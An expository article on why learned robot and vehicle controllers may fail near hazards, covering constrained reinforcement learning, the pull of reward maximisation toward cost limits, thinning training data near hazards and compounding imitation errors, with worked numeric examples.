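# Why learned controllers fail most where training data is thinnest near hazards

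## What learned controllers, hazards and constraint boundaries are

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that chooses actions for a robot, a vehicle or a simulated agent. A training procedure adjusts it until its choices match recorded behaviour or score well in practice runs, so engineers do not write its rules by hand. A common worry is that these controllers are least reliable near the limits of what is safe, because training gives them little practice there. A robot crossing a narrow beam illustrates most of the terms needed to test this.

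### A robot on a beam

In *PointWalker*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a 55 kg four-legged robot to cross stairs, gaps, stepping stones and balance beams at about one metre per second. The robot's body is 90 cm long, and the narrowest beams in training were 30 cm wide.

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the angle of each joint, the speed and tilt of the body, the shape of the ground and the friction under each foot. The controller receives only part of this. Its inputs are joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation and tilt, its own previous action, the operator's command and 350 laser-scanned points of nearby terrain. The robot cannot measure its forward speed without outside help, so the network has to estimate it. Fifty times a second, the controller outputs an *action*, which here is a target angle for each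 of the 12 joints. The *policy* is the rule that turns the controller's inputs into an action.

The *reward* is a number that the simulator computes at every step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total over time as large as possible. For this robot, matching the commanded speed raises the reward, while slipping, hard landings and feet that overhang an edge lower it. A fall ends the attempt, so the robot loses any reward still to come. Other designs leave the pace to the policy. In *Learning Agile Locomotion on Risky Terrains*, Zhang, Rudin and colleagues (2023) gave their main reward only for being near a target towards the end of each attempt. Their robot reached 2.5 m/s on beams 20 cm wide, though they had to lengthen the attempts slightly to calm its movements.

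Li and colleagues penalized bad footing in the reward. Developers who want a stricter limit add up violations separately, as a *cost*, and cap how much cost a policy may accumulate on average.

The *state distribution* is how often each state occurs when a given policy acts. Two policies can have different state distributions on the same beam. A clumsy policy spends much of its time falling off the start of the beam, while a good one spends much of its time walking along the middle.

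### Where the training data comes from

A policy can learn by imitation. People or scripted programs perform the task, a recorder stores what they observed and did, and the network learns to reproduce their choices. The data covers only the states the demonstrators visited, so the policy has nothing to copy in any other state. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a mathematical model of imitation in which the policy acts at random in any state absent from the data.

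In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to earn reward, and its own attempts produce its training data. Li and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated copies of their robot in parallel for about 50 hours. A curriculum, meaning a schedule that sets which terrains a policy trains on and when, narrowed the beams from 90 cm to 30 cm. The policy's skill determined what it practised next, because a robot that travelled more than half the length of its test square moved on to harder ground, and one that covered less than half the commanded distance moved back to easier ground.

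In a hybrid approach called offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm is trained to get high reward but learns only from a fixed set of recordings. It can estimate that an action nobody favoured would have been better, but it can't try that action to check.

All three cases raise the question of *coverage*, which is how well the training data represents the states and actions that the policy will meet or consider. Millions of recorded steps can still give poor coverage if nearly all of them show the same easy walking.

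### Hazards and the point of no return

A *hazard* is a set of states that counts as failure, such as the robot on the ground or the car against a wall. Some states are not yet failures, but every action available from them leads to one. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call these states irrecoverable, and give the example of a car heading toward a pedestrian too fast for even immediate braking to prevent a collision. The point of no return is the crossing into such states. Choosing which states count as failures is usually easy, but identifying the irrecoverable ones is harder because it requires knowing how the system moves, including, for a car, its stopping distance at every speed.

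*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a toy example. A spaceship hovers above the ground under gravity that gets stronger as it descends. It can fire its thrusters at two levels or let itself drop, and it has five possible states. In the fifth, it has crashed. In the fourth, it is still in the air, but no thrust can prevent a crash. In the third, exactly one action keeps it from ever crashing. The third is a *near-hazard state*, meaning that the hazard is a few steps away but still avoidable.

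On real machines, the line between recoverable and unrecoverable states is blurred. When outcomes are partly random, a state may leave a small chance of escaping failure whatever the controller does, so *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the boundary where failure within a set time becomes unavoidable with high probability. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise unavoidable falls in a humanoid robot, but the change from wobble to certain fall was gradual, so they had no clear moment to label. In each of 81,920 simulated runs, they labelled the first two thirds as safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling, and left the stretch in between out of the predictor's training. Any count of near-hazard states on a real robot requires a similar choice about where to draw the line.

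The phrase *constraint boundary* can mean an edge in the space of states or a limit on the total expected cost a policy may incur. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, use the first meaning. They treat a racing car as safe while it stays within 3 m of the centreline, so the boundary is the edge of the track. A policy that reaches its expected cost limit is on the second kind of boundary, though it may be far from any physical edge most of the time and incur the cost in a few bad moments.

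### The claim in two parts

The worry about learned controllers combines two propositions:

1. Training for high performance moves policies toward the limits of what is safe.
2. Near-hazard states are rare in the training data, and policies make larger errors there as a result.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of the pull toward limits by showing that when a cost limit binds, the best policy incurs as much expected cost as the limit allows. Applying this result to a physical boundary, such as the edge of a beam, takes a further argument.

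The conclusion needs both propositions. A racing policy trained only at the limit of tyre grip is always near a hazard, but it has plenty of data from there, so thin data gives no reason to expect it to do worse at the limit than elsewhere. A policy that imitates cautious drivers has almost no data from the edge of the road and would probably do badly there, but if it copies its teachers well, it seldom goes there. The predicted failures require a policy that goes near hazards but has learned little about how to act there.

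The two propositions are also in tension, because a policy that presses against a limit while it is still learning collects data there. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) uses this effect on a simulated hovering craft with a single state variable. The craft took its policy's preferred action wherever its current estimate of the safe region allowed, and samples accumulated near the limit because those actions led there. Over 20 practice runs and 196 samples, it failed four times, the last in run 15. By the end, its actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the action range, although its estimate still missed 43% of the truly safe combinations of state and action.

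One dimension is a very forgiving setting, but the result means that thin data near hazards needs a separate cause. For example, someone else may have collected the data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that human operators may stop recording when a collision seems imminent. Improvement may also reduce the data, since safer driving produces fewer dangerous events to learn from, as Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

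### Risk per visit and number of failures

"Fails most" can mean that a controller is especially likely to fail on each visit to a region, or that most of its failures happen there. The two are related because the number of failures in a region equals the number of visits times the risk per visit.

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 crossings of wide beams and falls on one in a hundred, then makes 100 crossings of narrow beams and falls on one in five. The narrow beams are twenty times as dangerous per crossing, but they account for only 20 falls, against 100 on the wide beams. A developer who wants fewer broken robots next month should probably work on the wide beams, while a researcher who wants to know whether thin data degrades control should look at the rate per crossing. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) recommends reporting both a rate and a total in a related case, where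 automated judges decide whether a robot has succeeded. The rate is the share of failures the judge misses, and the total is how many it misses in all.

Counting failures by the last moment they could have been avoided can also mislead. A robot that falls off a beam nearly always passes through near-hazard states on the way down, so this method would place almost every fall near the hazard, however good the training was. Some of these failures begin earlier, such as on the approach to a gap. When Li and colleagues removed the reward adjustment that lets their robot speed up before a gap, it reached an 80 cm gap with too little momentum, and its nose struck the far edge.

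### Less room for error

If the risk per visit does rise near hazards, thin training data is one explanation. The main alternative is that any controller, however well trained, has less room for error there.

Li and colleagues score each landing by checking for support within a disc of 8.5 cm radius under the foot. For the whole disc to have support, the centre of the foot must land within a strip 73 cm wide on a 90 cm beam, but only 13 cm wide on a 30 cm beam. Suppose a policy aims for the middle of every beam and its landings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 4 cm. Part of the disc then hangs over the edge in about one landing in ten on the narrow beam, and practically never on the wide one. The difference in beam width alone causes this gap, without any shortage of training data.

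Heim and colleagues measure this by counting, for each state, the actions that still allow the system to avoid failure forever (or, where actions vary continuously, by measuring how much of the range does so). A low value means that the controller has to be precise. Kumar and colleagues have a similar notion, the "critical state", and illustrate it with a narrow passage, where far fewer headings lead to the goal than in open space. Formally, a state is non-critical if a large set of actions is at most slightly worse than the best one. States near a hazard will often be critical, but so are some states away from hazards, such as when a robot is closing its gripper on an object.

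The two explanations can both be true. Tight tolerances demand more accuracy, which probably takes more data, so an amount that is ample far from a hazard may be too little near it. Some failures would remain however much data the controller had. Every controller fails past the point of no return, and if chance plays a part, even the best possible controller will sometimes fail just short of it. Only failures beyond those the best possible controller would have from the same state are relevant to training.

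### Changing only the data

Both explanations predict failures near the hazard, so mapping where failures occur cannot distinguish them. An experiment can, by varying the share of near-hazard states in the training data while keeping the task, robot, reward, learning algorithm and amount of data fixed. Each resulting policy is then tested in the same near-hazard situations. The risk per visit should fall as coverage improves if thin data causes the failures, but hardly change if lack of room does.

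Many informative comparisons do not meet this standard. Li and colleagues also trained a policy without the penalty for overhanging feet. Depending on the terrain, the unsupported share of its landings rose from 11.5–18.7% to 32.4–57.2%, and the real robot slipped off a stepping stone and fell. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a humanoid trained without an edge term climbed real stairs in 8 of 10 trials, against 10 of 10 with it, though ten trials each are too few to rule out luck. Both comparisons change the reward, and they show that a policy can step badly at edges because its training objective barely discouraged it. This is a third possible cause, separate from thin data and lack of room.

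Kumar and colleagues come closer to the standard, on simulated grasping tasks. They trained the same offline algorithm on recordings of an expert script and then on an equal amount of data from a noisier version of that script, including failed attempts. With the noisier data, success rose from 51.9% to 92.4% on one task and from 23.5% to 85.7% on another. Because the tasks did not change, lack of room cannot explain gains of that size. But the noisier data widened coverage everywhere, so the gains cannot be attributed specifically to near-hazard states. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) controls the data more strictly, comparing two training sets that share 200 demonstrations and differ only in which policy collected 1,000 further episodes. The set from the policy with broader coverage gave better predictions of what would happen next, though better prediction does not establish better control.

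Dallas and colleagues trained a safety filter, a program that overrides the driver when the car is about to leave the safe region. They computed trajectories on which the car barely stays on the track and added states from them to the training data. Uniform sampling rarely produces such states. The filter learned faster and failed less often than with uniform sampling. This is good evidence that thin data near a boundary causes errors there, at least in a network trained to locate that boundary.

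*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tested the opposite change, with a less expected result. It kept only the 20% of recorded trajectories with the lowest cost, which thinned the data around the constraint boundary, and retrained its policy on them. The policy stayed within its cost limit on every task evaluated, and its reward generally fell. Thinner data made this policy more conservative and no less safe, likely because the method keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour and the remaining trajectories were the cautious ones. The cut also shrank the dataset by four fifths, which could lower reward by itself. Retraining on a random fifth of the same trajectories would have separated the two effects.

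## Why maximising reward moves a policy toward its limits

Researchers usually use a *constrained Markov decision process* to study how maximising reward moves a policy toward its limits. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let R be a policy's expected total reward over an attempt, and C its expected total cost. The problem is to find the policy with the largest R among those with C ≤ d, where d is a fixed limit. Both totals usually weight a reward or cost k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ a little below 1, so later ones count less.

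### The best policy uses the whole allowance

The boundary optimality theorem in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which every best policy has an expected cost of exactly d, the allowance. There must be finitely many states and actions, and at least one policy must stay within the allowance. Every policy that would earn the most reward without the allowance must also exceed it.

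The proof works by mixing two policies. Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route with reward 10 and cost 0, or a fast route with reward 16 and an even chance of a collision, which has cost 1. The fast route's expected cost is therefore 0.5, and the robot's expected cost per trip may not exceed 0.1. Always taking the slow route uses none of this allowance. If the robot takes the fast route on one trip in ten, its expected reward rises to 10.6 and its expected cost to 0.05. Each further percentage point of fast trips adds 0.06 to the reward and 0.005 to the cost, so the reward is highest when the share reaches 20%, where the expected reward is 11.2 and the expected cost is exactly 0.1.

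For the general case, suppose that some best permitted policy has a cost below d. Take any policy that maximises reward without the limit. Its reward must be strictly higher than the permitted policy's, because the conditions rule out a reward-maximising policy with a cost at or below d. Mixing a small share of it into the permitted policy raises the reward, and because the permitted policy's cost is below d, a small enough share keeps the mixture's cost at or below d. The mixture is then a permitted policy with a higher reward, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the best.

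This argument works only if a single policy can achieve the same reward and cost as a mixture of two policies, which it can. We can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. R and C are weighted sums of these frequencies, so averaging two policies' frequencies also averages their rewards and costs. A single policy can reproduce the averaged frequencies by choosing actions in each state in the right proportions.

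The result can fail when the available policies are restricted. If the delivery robot must take the same route every time, it has only two options, and the better permitted one is the slow route, which has zero cost. A neural network of a given size also cannot represent every policy, so the paper extends the theorem only to networks that can match the best reward any permitted policy achieves.

### Tempting policies

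Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, had reached a similar result with a different kind of mixture. They call a policy *tempting* if it earns more than the best permitted policy. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no permitted policy can earn more than the best one. For the delivery robot, any policy that takes the fast route on more than 20% of trips is tempting.

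They prove in Lemma 2 that if a tempting policy exists, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. In their proof, a weighted coin toss before each attempt decides whether to follow the tempting policy or the permitted one, and the choice holds until the attempt ends. An ordinary policy depends only on the current state, not on an earlier coin toss, so the lemma uses a larger class of policies that can depend on both.

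Liu and colleagues remark that most environments do not need the enlarged class of policies, because the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a connected set. That argument seems too quick, because connectedness guarantees only that some policy sits exactly at the limit, and that policy could earn less reward than one inside the limit. Averaging frequencies, as in the boundary optimality theorem, gives a firmer reason for dropping the coin flip, at least when states and actions are finite.

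The lemma also holds only in expectation. No single trip by the delivery robot costs 0.1, because each one costs either 0 or 1.

Liu and colleagues infer that the best policy is fragile, since any disturbance that raises its cost puts it over the limit, and they tested this by corrupting the observations of simulated agents. They also derived a bound on the harm from one corrupted observation. In a given state, the extra expected cost is at most

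2Lε × (p·c + γc/(1 − γ)).

Here ε is the largest possible error in the observation, L measures how sharply the policy's choice of action changes with the observation, and c is the largest cost of a single step. The term p is the chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step under the riskiest available action. States next to a hazard have a higher p and so a higher bound. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states.

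The advice is sensible, but the bound gives it little support. The experiments used γ = 0.995, so γ/(1 − γ) = 199. Raising p from 0 to 1 then increases the bracket by only about half a percent, from 199c to 200c. The bound is loose because it allows for the maximum cost at every later step. An upper bound also can't show that actual harm is greater near hazards.

### At the cost limit but far from a hazard

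The delivery robot's best policy reaches the limit on expected cost while spending little time near a hazard. It takes a harmless route on four trips in five and a route with a 50% chance of a collision on the fifth.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) argue in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that limits on expected cost have a serious weakness, because the optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. In one of their experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, an agent drove a car to a series of goals under an average cost limit of 25 per attempt. It met the limit with a mean cost of 24.4, but 36% of attempts went over 25. Those attempts averaged 46, so the others must have averaged about 12.

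On a task that involves driving in circles, another agent had a mean cost of only 3.9, but about 3% of its attempts had costs above 25. Those attempts averaged 112 and made up almost nine tenths of its total cost. A mean cost near the limit is therefore poor evidence that a policy spends its time in near-hazard states, as is a low one that it never gets into serious trouble.

### A walker beside a ledge

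Maximising reward under a cost limit pushes a policy towards a physical edge only if moving closer to that edge increases reward. This is common, since the shortest path often runs past an obstacle and the fastest line through a bend often touches its inside.

Suppose a walker has to pass a ledge and chooses to keep a distance m from it. Each metre of distance lengthens the detour and costs 1. A fall costs 100. The walker's actual position differs from the intended one by a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and it falls if the error toward the ledge exceeds m. The expected total is

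m + 100 × (probability of a fall at distance m).

Moving a centimetre closer to the ledge shortens the detour but increases the expected number of falls. Far from the ledge, the shorter detour matters more, while very close to it, the added falls do. The two effects balance at about 0.35 m, where the probability of a fall is about 0.00027, or one in 3,700.

Now suppose the walker has misjudged its accuracy and the true standard deviation is 0.15 m. At the same distance, the probability of a fall is about 0.0105, roughly 39 times higher. A walker that knew its true error would have kept about 0.50 m away and fallen about once in 2,400 passes.

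The same misjudgement would hardly matter for a walker that stayed a metre from the ledge, because a fall would remain practically impossible at either level of error. It matters here because maximising reward moves the walker closer to the ledge until the added risk of falling, calculated from its own estimate of its accuracy, outweighs the reward gained. If that estimate comes mostly from easy ground, it may be wrong near the ledge, where accuracy matters most.

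The outcome also depends on the walker's skill and on the price of a fall:

| Assumed standard deviation | Price of a fall | Best distance | Chance of a fall if the assumption is right | Chance if the true deviation is 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 100 | 0.35 m | 0.027% | 1.05% |
| 0.05 m | 100 | 0.18 m | 0.013% | 0.74% |
| 0.10 m | 10,000 | 0.46 m | 0.0002% | 0.11% |

Doubling the walker's accuracy only halves its falls, because it uses most of the improvement to walk closer to the ledge. If it had stayed 0.35 m away, it would almost never fall. This is probably the clearest sense in which better performance moves a controller toward a hazard. Making the penalty for a fall a hundred times larger moves the walker only 11 cm farther from the ledge. That greatly reduces the risk, but it also makes the walker's estimate of the risk more sensitive to error, because the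 same misjudgement now multiplies the chance of a fall by about 500 instead of 39.

The walker would stay well away from the ledge if a longer route did not reduce its reward. How much reward a policy gains by taking a little more risk varies enormously between tasks. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained agents that take the cost allowance as an input, so that it can be changed without retraining. On a task where a simulated robot has to press buttons, raising the allowance from 0 to 25 raised the average reward from 1.4 to 13.4. For a simulated runner with a speed limit, the same change raised it by less than 1%, from 3,027 to 3,054. Even so, with an allowance of 25 the runner used all of it, incurring an average cost of 25.3, as one would expect from an optimiser that pursues any increase in reward, however small.

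### Walking along a cliff

A standard example from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how a learning agent is drawn toward a physical edge. The agent moves one square at a time across a grid, from a start to a goal with a cliff between them. It loses one point for each step and 100 points for stepping into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest safe path runs along the edge of the cliff, and a longer one goes through the upper part of the grid.

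Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep a table of estimates, one for each action in each square, of the total reward that will follow. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but one time in ten it picks an action at random in order to explore. The algorithms differ in how they update the table after a step:

- Q-learning moves the estimate toward the reward just received plus the *highest* estimate available in the new square.
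- SARSA moves it toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the action that the agent *actually takes* next, including any random one.

The best action on an edge square is to continue along the cliff, which never causes a fall, so Q-learning values the square as if the agent will never slip. SARSA's estimates include the slips. With four directions to choose from, a random action points at the cliff a quarter of the time, so each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of a fall and an expected loss of 2.5 points. Walking one row further up adds only two steps to the whole journey, so the detour is clearly worthwhile for an agent that explores at this rate.

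Q-learning therefore learned the path along the edge, and SARSA learned the longer path. The Q-learning agent occasionally fell off the cliff and earned less reward during training than the SARSA agent, although the edge path is optimal for an agent that never acts at random.

Thin data probably doesn't explain these falls, because the Q-learning agent constantly walks along the edge and so has plenty of data there. Its estimates are also accurate for the policy they describe, but the agent acts more erratically than that policy. In the ledge example, this is like choosing a distance from the edge as if the walker's error were zero. Cliff walking is therefore good evidence that maximising reward can lead a policy to an edge, but it doesn't show whether scarce data then makes the policy worse there.

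The SARSA agent keeps away from the cliff only because it sometimes takes random actions during training. If the share of random actions falls gradually to zero, both algorithms end up on the edge path. A developer who removes the random actions before deployment also removes the reason for the longer path, even if the real machine will slip for other reasons, such as a wet floor or a worn motor.

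### When the pull is weak or absent

The boundary optimality theorem does not apply if the highest-reward policy already satisfies the limit. With an allowance of 0.6, the delivery robot takes the fast route every time, at a cost of 0.5. Liu and colleagues call such problems non-tempting and note that a standard algorithm can solve them by maximising reward and ignoring cost. The resulting policy may still be unsafe in absolute terms. The robot collides on half its trips and counts as "safe" only because the allowance is generous.

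A large enough penalty for failure can also keep a policy from crossing a limit. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses controllers that receive a fixed penalty whenever they fail. It proves that there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure from every state where failure is still avoidable. Such a controller also collects as much reward as the best controller that never fails, so in theory a larger penalty does no harm.

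The proof assumes that the system is deterministic and that failure follows within T steps of the point of no return. The required penalty can be very large for a controller that discounts future rewards heavily, because a penalty that arrives T steps later is multiplied by γ^T, where γ is the discount factor. With T = 100, the penalty has to be about 2.7 times larger to make up for discounting if γ is 0.99, and about 38,000 times larger if γ is 0.9.

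Penalising failure this way doesn't necessarily keep a policy away from the edge. In the cliff grid without random actions, the path along the edge is the shortest and never leads to a fall, so it remains optimal even if the penalty rises from 100 points to a million. On the ledge, where movement is random, no finite penalty brings the chance of a fall to zero, because a normal distribution always leaves some chance of a very large error.

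Penalties work less well when the developer wants to allow a small amount of risk. Suppose the delivery robot loses p points of reward per unit of cost. The fast route is then worth 16 − 0.5p and the slow one 10. The best policy always takes the fast route if p is below 12 and always takes the slow one if p is above 12. At exactly 12, every mix of the two routes is equally good, so no penalty makes the 20% share set by the allowance the single best choice. Massiani and colleagues find the same problem in a small example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

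Many algorithms respond by raising the penalty during training when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO* that the penalty tends to lag behind the policy. The policy breaks the limit while the penalty is too small, and then the penalty grows too large and makes the policy too cautious. The policy can therefore swing back and forth across its cost limit, so whether it ends up above or below the limit depends partly on when the developer stops training.

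Finally, training may stop well inside the limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that this often happens with standard gradient-based methods. Its experiment compared a new method with CRPO and ESPO on a single Safety Gymnasium task, in which a simple robot navigates to goals. CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost depending on whether the policy meets the limit, while ESPO combines the two directions of improvement according to how far they conflict. Both settled well inside the limit. The new method, which steers the policy toward the limit from either side, stayed much closer to it and earned the most reward.

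The paper also shows that leaving part of the cost allowance unused wastes reward only if the changes to the policy that raise cost also raise reward. This is true of the delivery robot, which gains 12 points of reward per unit of cost. If it stops at a 10% share of fast trips, half of its allowance is unused, and using half of the remainder would add 0.3 points of reward. Where reward and cost don't rise together, small changes to a policy that stops inside the limit may not increase its reward.

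Results from more tasks suggest that whether a policy stops inside the limit depends heavily on the algorithm. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested several existing methods on 22 tasks with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, a common method that adjusts its penalty during training, had an average cost above 21 on all but one task and above 25 on ten of them. On the robot navigation task from the previous experiment, it averaged 21.1. A variant that ends an attempt as soon as the cost exceeds the limit averaged below 20 on 16 of the 22 tasks.

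Agents that came close to the limit also did not necessarily perform well. On the task of driving a car to goals, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 14.8 at a cost of 22.6, while Moghimi and Ávila Pires' agent, whose training penalised only cost above the limit, earned 33.3 at a cost of 11.0. The theorem describes the best possible policy, and an algorithm that falls far short of it can reach the limit while driving poorly.

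## Why data thins out near hazards and errors grow there

A policy that learns from its own attempts collects less data about the states near a hazard as it gets better at avoiding that hazard. Liu and Feng argue that this feedback makes self-driving cars particularly hard to improve.

### How quickly the data thins

Suppose a walking robot trains in rounds of a million steps. In an early round, one step in 1,000 is in a near-hazard state, which gives 1,000 samples. After the robot improves, the share drops to one in 100,000, which gives only 10 samples. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundredfold loss of data makes it ten times larger. If the robot goes on to fall from 20% of these states, the standard error of the estimated fall rate is 1.3 percentage points in the early round and 13 in the later one.

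Ten samples near a hazard may also provide less information than ten independent ones. A robot that acts fifty times a second takes ten actions in a fifth of a second, so all ten samples could come from one stumble.

The developer could run 100 million steps to get back to 1,000 samples, which is feasible in a fast simulator but rarely on a real machine. Keeping old data also helps, but it comes from a less skilled policy that may have reached the edge differently, for example slowly when the new policy reaches it fast. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discard old data after each update, and the network can then forget what it learned from that data.

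Thinner data doesn't necessarily mean more failures. Suppose the loss of data doubles the risk of a fall per visit, from 20% to 40%. An early round with 1,000 visits to states near hazards still has 200 falls, while a later round with 10 visits has only four. If the policy becomes bad enough to visit these states often, it also starts collecting data there again, so the feedback seems more likely to stall improvement than to reverse it. The policy will probably reach these states rarely but handle them poorly when it does.

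### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng call the problem the *curse of rarity* and prove a theorem about its effect on training. Training a neural network means making small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The *gradient* gives the direction and strength of the change to each parameter that would most improve the objective. The training algorithm can't compute the gradient exactly, so it estimates it by averaging the contributions of a batch of samples.

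If a share p of the samples is safety-critical, their rarity is r = −log₁₀ p, so one critical sample in 10,000 gives r = 4. The theorem compares two estimates of the gradient from the same batch. The full estimate averages the contributions of all samples. The filtered estimate sets the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero but still divides by the size of the whole batch.

Let Y be one sample's contribution to the gradient of one parameter. The theorem makes two assumptions:

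1. The contributions of ordinary samples average to zero.
2. Y² is as large on average for ordinary samples as for critical ones.

Both estimates are then right on average, and the variance of the full estimate is at least 10^r times that of the filtered one.

Liu and Feng prove this in a few lines. By the first assumption, dropping the ordinary samples leaves the mean m unchanged. By the second, it reduces the mean square from E[Y²] to p·E[Y²]. A variance is a mean square minus a squared mean, so the filtered variance per sample is

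p·E[Y²] − m² ≤ p·E[Y²] − p·m² = p × (full variance per sample).

The inequality holds because p is at most 1. Since p = 10^(−r), the full variance is at least 10^r times as large.

Suppose, for example, that every critical sample contributes +1 and each ordinary sample contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability, which satisfies both assumptions. In a batch of a million samples with r = 4, the 100 or so critical samples add up to about 100. The ordinary samples add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, so the full estimate has the wrong sign about 46% of the time.

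| Rarity r | Critical samples in a million | Noise in the full sum | Noise in the filtered sum | Chance that the full estimate has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 16% |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 46% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 3 | 49.6% |

Liu and Feng conclude that the variance of the full estimate grows exponentially with r, because they expect rarity to have little effect on the filtered variance. In this example, the filtered variance shrinks with rarity and the full variance stays the same. The practical conclusion still holds, because the signal shrinks while the noise in the full estimate does not. Filtering helps greatly, but it can't replace missing data. The filtered estimate's error rises from 10% of the signal at r = 4 to about 32% at r = 5.

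Liu and Feng report that in safety-critical perception tasks for self-driving cars, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one. Existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one.

### How far the theorem's assumptions hold

The assumption that ordinary data contributes nothing on average is the harder one to satisfy. In Liu and Feng's example, a program learns to control the traffic around a self-driving car to provoke dangerous situations for testing. It learns almost nothing from uneventful stretches of road, so the assumption is reasonable there. But a policy that drives the car learns to keep its lane and choose its speed from those stretches, so if it trained only on emergencies, it might learn to brake well but steer badly.

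Liu and Feng note that the assumption need not hold exactly, provided that the ordinary contribution is much smaller than the critical one. At r = 4 this leaves little room for error, because ordinary samples outnumber critical ones by 10,000 to one. If ordinary samples contribute +1 in 50.5% of cases instead of 50%, their average is only 0.01, but together they account for 99% of the gradient. The filtered estimate has little noise, but it misses that 99%.

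The first assumption becomes more plausible late in training, when the policy has little left to learn from ordinary driving. But each ordinary sample may then also contribute little, which would break the second assumption. If ordinary contributions are ±0.1 while critical ones stay at +1, filtering reduces the variance by a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold best at the start of training, when the parameters are random, but that is also when a driving policy has the most to learn from ordinary roads.

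The factor of 10^r is therefore best read as an unfavourable case, and probably overstates the effect for most driving policies. The theorem also concerns noise in the learning signal, which slows learning everywhere. It doesn't show how large a policy's errors in states near hazards will be when training ends.

### Mistakes that demonstrations never correct

Imitation can leave even larger gaps in the data, because a skilled demonstrator may never visit near-hazard states. A policy that copies the demonstrator can still reach them by mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting harm can grow with the square of the task's length.

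Suppose the task takes T steps and each step costs at most 1. In the states the expert visits, the policy differs from the expert with an average probability of ε per step. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in states that the demonstrations cover. Afterwards it may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. A first mistake at step t then costs at most T − t + 1. If the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

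ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The expected cost can be higher if mistakes are concentrated at the start. An average error rate of ε allows an error probability of Tε at the first step and zero afterwards, for an expected cost of Tε × T = T²ε. This is Ross and Bagnell's bound, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to examples where the cost grows this way.

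Suppose a robot crosses a beam in ten seconds, or 500 steps, and makes one mistake per 100,000 steps. About one crossing in 200 contains a mistake. If the robot corrects each mistake at once, it averages 0.005 bad steps per crossing. If it never recovers, a mistake spoils about 250 steps, and the average rises to 1.25.

Doubling the length of the beam roughly quadruples the number of bad steps but only doubles the share of crossings that contain a mistake. If a fall ends the attempt and counts once, the expected number of extra falls is at most Tε, which grows in proportion to length. The quadratic bound therefore fits losses that keep adding up, such as time spent off the road, better than it fits collisions.

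Vodrahalli's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (2017) describe a game in which recovery is especially hard. In each round, the player sees a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. After the first round, the correct rule combines the new digit with the player's previous press. After one wrong press, following the rule gives wrong answers until a second mistake cancels the first, and an expert who never errs can't demonstrate this recovery. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for errors that feed back like this. With one slip per 1,000 presses, it gives about 4.7 wrong presses in 100 rounds and 17.7 in 200.

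### When mistakes compound less

The quadratic bound is loose if the policy can recover. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the *learned policy* visits. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

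Demonstrations alone don't guarantee a low error rate in those states, so some methods ask the expert to label them. Near a hazard, u can also be large regardless of the data, because one wrong action can leave the robot too little room for even an expert to recover.

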